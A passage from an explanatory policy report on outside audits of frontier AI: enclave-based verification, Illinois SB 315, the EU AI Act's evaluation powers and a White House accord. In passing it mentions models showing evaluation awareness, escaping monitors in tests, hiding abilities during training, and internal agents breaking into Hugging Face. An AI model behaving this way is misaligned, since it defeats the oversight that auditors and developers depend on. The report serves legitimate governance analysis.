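Both sides also have to trust the chip manufacturer, which issues the certificates and writes the lowest layers of software, keeping their source secret. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable partly because those layers are identical for every customer, so an operator cannot alter them to target one victim. CERN similarly relied on Siemens's hidden functions, but Siemens had no stake in whether GSI's program passed. NVIDIA, however, sells chips to the companies under audit, and a government checking a rival country's models might not trust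 a manufacturer based there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists Huawei, Google and NVIDIA among the designers that have built or announced such features, so the parties may eventually have some choice of manufacturer.

Song adds that attestation ties an audit to particular graphics processors and does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer that normally uses other hardware would have to move its model, and any software that affects the model's behavior, to those processors for the audit.

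### Unexpected results

An enclave works best when the verifier knows beforehand what to run. But auditors often choose each test based on the results of the last, as in the UK AI Security Institute's game. If a developer took two days to approve each new piece of code, an audit of 20 working days would allow at most ten rounds.

The developer also learns something from each request for approval. The test questions can stay encrypted, but a program that compares activations before and after the word "evaluation" would reveal that the verifier suspects evaluation awareness. Redacting parts of the code would help, but would make the developer less willing to approve it. The standard interface in the conference paper would ease both problems, but only for operations its designers had foreseen.

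Developers may adopt the hardware for reasons other than auditing. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes research into using it to protect users' data and the company's model weights. If a company already runs its models in enclaves, adding an audit should be cheaper than building a separate system for it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

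### People, premises and shared standards

Many of a developer's secrets are outside the model. An enclave could not have protected the secrets Anthropic removed from METR's report, because METR's staff had to read and understand them to do their work. Nor can an enclave protect what an engineer tells an assessor in an interview.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, set up a taskforce to consider these wider risks. Google supported the project, and 39 experts from developers, evaluators and other organisations contributed. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the taskforce, identifies seven kinds of risk that come with outside access. The second column below is an assessment of what an enclave could do about each, based on how enclaves work.

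| Risk in the RUSI report | Likely help from an enclave |
|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Strong, if the hardware and the exit controls hold |
| Reconstruction of its abilities from what evaluators see | Partial, through limits on output |
| Manipulation of the model | Strong, because changes affect only a temporary copy |
| Ways around its safeguards | Little, because a successful prompt is short and is often the finding itself |
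| Accidental exposure | Partial, because people still handle the results |
| Stolen login details | Little, because the thief appears to be the evaluator |
| Access that continues after the audit | Strong for the model, none for documents already read |

The risks that remain mostly involve people. Hurel and colleagues therefore combine technical controls with procedures and contracts, and assign each control to the developer, the evaluator or both. They draw on familiar security principles, such as giving people only the access their task requires, ending it on a fixed date and assuming an intruder may already be inside. An evaluator who needs transcripts for three weeks would get an account that covers only those transcripts and then expires.

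The data centre also needs protection. The report lists the design of the servers, network, power and cooling systems among the information an evaluator might receive, and places full access to it at the most sensitive level. Someone who visits to confirm which machines are running an audit could learn some of this just by walking through the building.

Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms, turn them into shared security standards and revise these as threats change. Their own report shows the need for common terms, because it adopts the three access levels of Charnock and colleagues but defines them differently. It puts some activations in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues reserve activations for AL3. It also moves the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning from AL1 to AL2. A developer and an evaluator could therefore sign a contract for "AL2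 access" and later find that they disagree about whether the evaluator may examine any of the model's activations.

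## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

METR worked inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research inside OpenAI, because the companies invited them. Companies that invite auditors can limit their work and decide whether to invite them back. In 2026, some outside auditing came to depend less on developers' goodwill. Illinois passed a law that requires annual outside audits from 2028, and the European Commission gained the power to examine models itself. Six companies also promised the White House that they would hire outside auditors, though nobody can force them to.

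California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports and to report serious incidents, but neither requires an audit like the one in Illinois, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

### What Illinois requires

The strictest rules in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer cannot stay below the limit by dividing its training into stages. But the amount of computation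 is only a rough guide to a model's ability, and the Act does not require an audit of a company that never exceeds the computing limit, however capable its models become.

Each large developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which an ability counts as dangerous, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of models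 the company uses internally.

From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with these rules. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days to comply with this requirement. The audit also covers the reports that developers publish with each new model, and the summaries of internal risks that they send to the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months. It does not cover the separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

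Suppose a company commits in its framework to having staff review every alert about its internal agents within 24 hours. The auditor draws 200 alerts at random from the logs and finds that staff took longer than that to review 12 of them (6 per cent). A single counterexample was enough to refute one of GSI's requirements, but the Illinois auditor has to decide whether the company has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act does not define. The auditor must also describe any material deviation and the reasons for it.

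The audit will not show whether the monitors work. A company whose monitors miss nine out of ten dangerous actions will still pass if its staff review every alert on time. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, treats the audit as a shift from transparency to verification, which is fair, although the auditor mainly verifies that a company keeps promises it wrote for itself.

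The audit also covers the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements by developers about catastrophic risk, which gives the auditor more scope. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot escape its monitors, but its own tests show that the model did so in 3 trials out of 100. The company may have followed its framework, but an auditor who found those results would still have to ask whether the announcement was misleading. The company could reply that it made the statement in good faith and that the statement was reasonable at the time, which is a defence under the Act.

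### How detailed a framework should be

California's SB 53 also relies on frameworks that companies write for themselves. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies powers to verify the companies' claims. California still has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports.

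The level of detail matters even more in Illinois, because an outside auditor will check every year whether each large developer has followed its framework. A promise to "test for biological risks as appropriate" is almost impossible to break. An auditor could more easily check whether a developer had kept a promise to test every model with 50 volunteers before release, and to add safeguards if the model raises their success rate by ten percentage points. But the developer could also more easily break that promise, so a cautious company lawyer would prefer the vague one.

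Officials could require a named test, a numerical threshold and a responsible manager for each risk. The Carnegie report cautions that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies. A test that officials prescribe in January may be useless by the summer. Officials could avoid this by requiring every framework to contain definite tests but letting each company choose them. The company would then have to defend its choice in public.

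The report also concludes that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators and assessors. Some of its contributors have an interest in how that happens. One writer works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### What an Illinois auditor may see and publish

The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The Act does not mention running a model or interviewing staff, and it appoints nobody to settle disputes about what is necessary. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents, and an auditor could respond that checking a company's account of its safeguards requires testing them.

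To protect its secrets, the developer may require auditors to work on its premises and may forbid them to take notes, make copies or keep anything. Under these conditions, an auditor can confirm that a policy exists but could not compare 500 test transcripts with a published failure rate from memory. The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally require them to record their evidence, so a complete ban on notes might make a proper audit impossible.

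Employees who want to help the auditor have little protection. The Act forbids developers from punishing certain safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the state, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it doesn't list the auditor. An engineer who tells the auditor that half the monitors were switched off may not have the protection they would get by telling the Attorney General.

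Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. These grounds are narrower than those METR accepted at Anthropic, which could remove anything non-public, though "trade secrets" might cover much of the same evidence. The Illinois Act also leaves the developer to explain the redactions and doesn't give auditors the right METR had to tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the missing material.

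Officials may see no more than the public. The state's emergency agency and the Attorney General receive the redacted report and can request access to the report "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have one sometimes. But the Act does not require developers to provide one. Britain's arrangement for Huawei was stricter, because the Oversight Board could report fully to the government even when Huawei claimed secrecy.

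A developer that skips the audit, misleads the public or breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs $1 million or more, so the fine for skipping a first audit might be no more than the cost of the audit. Bad publicity may deter a developer more than the fine.

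### The European Commission's evaluations

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) lets EU officials examine general-purpose models themselves. The European Commission can demand documents and other information from any company that provides such a model in the EU. If this information is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the law, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises such models, may evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel. The Commission has been able to use these powers since August 2026.

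*Article 92*, on the European Commission's website, sets out how the AI Office can get access to a model. The Office can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and it can request access through an interface "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". This wording seems broad enough to cover activations and gradients, which a verifier would need in order to look for concealed abilities. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal.

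An implementing regulation sets out the procedure and requires the European Commission to specify the technical means, the components and the conditions of access. The EU's voluntary Code for developers, by contrast, provides for only "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. A precise request for the activations of one model gives the developer less room to offer something else, though the developer can still object that the request is disproportionate.

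The AI Act requires the Commission, its experts and everyone else who applies the law to protect trade secrets and source code. They may request only what they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. The examiner can therefore see the developer's secrets but must not pass them on. Illinois allows the auditor, but not officials, to see such secrets.

A verifier's secret test questions could cause difficulty if the Commission later seeks to fine a company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation, in force since 10 August, also covers a company's access to the file and its right to comment on preliminary findings before the Commission imposes a fine. A company that failed a test will want to see the questions to defend itself. If the Commission discloses them, it may not be able to use them again, since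 the company could train its next model on them.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Refusing access is itself an offence. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

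These powers are much stronger than those of Illinois, but the Commission does not have to use them. A European developer may therefore never face an evaluation, while Illinois developers will face an audit every year. The AI Act also excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, which may put internal agents like those that broke into Hugging Face outside the Commission's authority. The Illinois law expressly covers internal use and the risk that a model will get around its overseers.

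### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the six leaders as Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX.

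*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent board members receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

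The accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have their board committees meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

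The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to check. This could be useful, because a weak standard is easier to correct in draft. But an auditor who helps write the standards in January will later have to judge whether they were good enough. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* about a similar case, in which a firm evaluates controls it helped design.

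The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working. In the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean testing the models themselves. It is also unclear whether existing evaluators count. OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as part of fulfilling the accord, but Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and METR took none from Anthropic, so neither is a hired auditor in the ordinary sense.

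Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who doubts that the public should put so much faith in self-policing after the recent hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center thinks only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. But according to the accord, it may make sense to turn its steps into law "over time".

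### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make the largest AI companies submit their models to independent audits. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed parts of it on 15 September, two weeks before the accord. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI had never before backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The bill was then before Congress, and no vote on it has been reported since. A discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains provisions on independent verification.

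Companies disagree about what should follow a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares proposals that OpenAI and Anthropic published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's, the evaluator cannot block a model's release, so a developer could publish a critical report and release the model on the same day. Anthropic proposed a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, in which the government could stop or reverse a release if the model failed its tests. Errors would be more serious under this system, since a false alarm would keep a safe model off the market and a mistaken pass would carry the government's approval.

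A federal law could also replace the Illinois audit. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal standard if that standard requires independent audits at least as strict as its own and has equivalent rules on reporting incidents. The accord is unlikely to qualify because it is voluntary.

### One dispute under three sets of rules

| | Illinois | European Union | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
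| Duty | Audit every year from 2028 | Commission may open an evaluation | Promise to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Access | Materials "reasonably necessary" | Interfaces, other technical means, source code | No terms reported |
| Secrecy | Developer may require work on its premises and forbid notes | Officials and experts must protect trade secrets | No terms reported |
| Auditor's qualifications | Competence, no financial interest in the developer | Expertise, independence from every AI provider | "Independent", not defined |
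| Publication | Redacted report within 30 days | Article 92 requires none | Report to a board committee |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

The differences would matter if an auditor suspected that a model had learned to hide an ability halfway through training and asked to test an earlier checkpoint, but the developer refused. In Illinois, the auditor could record in its report which information it had reviewed. The Attorney General might then sue the company, arguing that the checkpoint was reasonably necessary material. The Commission could name the checkpoint in a formal request and fine the developer for withholding it. Under the accord, the auditor could complain to the board committee, whose members answer to the developer.

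### Who should approve the auditors

None of these arrangements licenses AI auditors. Illinois requires "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet this condition by hiring consultants, and the developer chooses the auditor.

Illinois requires audits but does not register auditors. California and Virginia have begun to regulate the profession. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws passed in 2026. SB 813 directs a state agency to convene working groups on standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. California does not require frontier developers to use the registered auditors. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to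 recommend a licensing system, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

California's ban on unregistered audits could affect evaluators already working there. If "audit" includes what METR did at Anthropic, METR would have to register, and its right to do that work would depend on standards that do not exist yet. A broad definition of "audit" would keep out incompetent firms but might also exclude a small research group with an unusual skill.

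Desai would rely on the methods of the existing assurance profession. She notes that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, review by other assessors and, where appropriate, accreditation, in which a recognised body checks the auditor. As an early example, she cites a service offered jointly by the American accountants' institute and the company AIUC. It combines a standard examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents.

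Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain customers from an accreditation rule. Staff at the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, helped legislators with the Illinois and California measures, so its praise for those measures is not independent either. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, and the gap Desai describes is real. She also concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to examine every part of an AI system.

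Accreditation is easier when auditors have an agreed method, as TÜV SÜD's inspectors did, because an accreditation body can check whether they follow it. For now, a regulator could sensibly accredit AI auditors for the parts of an audit that have established methods, such as security and record-keeping, and require them to disclose their methods and error rates for the rest.

### Who should pay them

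Illinois lets the developer pay the auditor as long as the fee does not depend on the result, but neither may have a financial interest in the other. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether the rule would stop Anthropic from hiring an auditor such as Accenture, which earns money from services based on Anthropic's models.

The rule on fees also leaves auditors with their largest incentive to please developers, which is the prospect of being rehired. An auditor that charges $1 million a year and hopes to keep a client for five years has $4 million in future fees at stake when it writes its first report. The developer cannot pay the auditor less for a bad result, but it can hire another firm the following year. The Act sets no minimum term for auditors and does not require a developer to explain why it replaced one.

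The EU avoids this problem by paying the experts itself. Members of the scientific panel must be independent of every AI provider, and the European Commission pays them under its own financial rules for the tasks it assigns. But public pay may not attract people whom the companies are also trying to hire.

Illinois could have large developers pay for audits while the state chooses the auditors. From 2027, these developers must file disclosure statements with the state's emergency agency and pay fees that divide the cost of administering the Act among them. If legislators added the cost of audits to those fees, the agency could appoint the auditors, and a developer that disliked a report could not replace the firm that wrote it.
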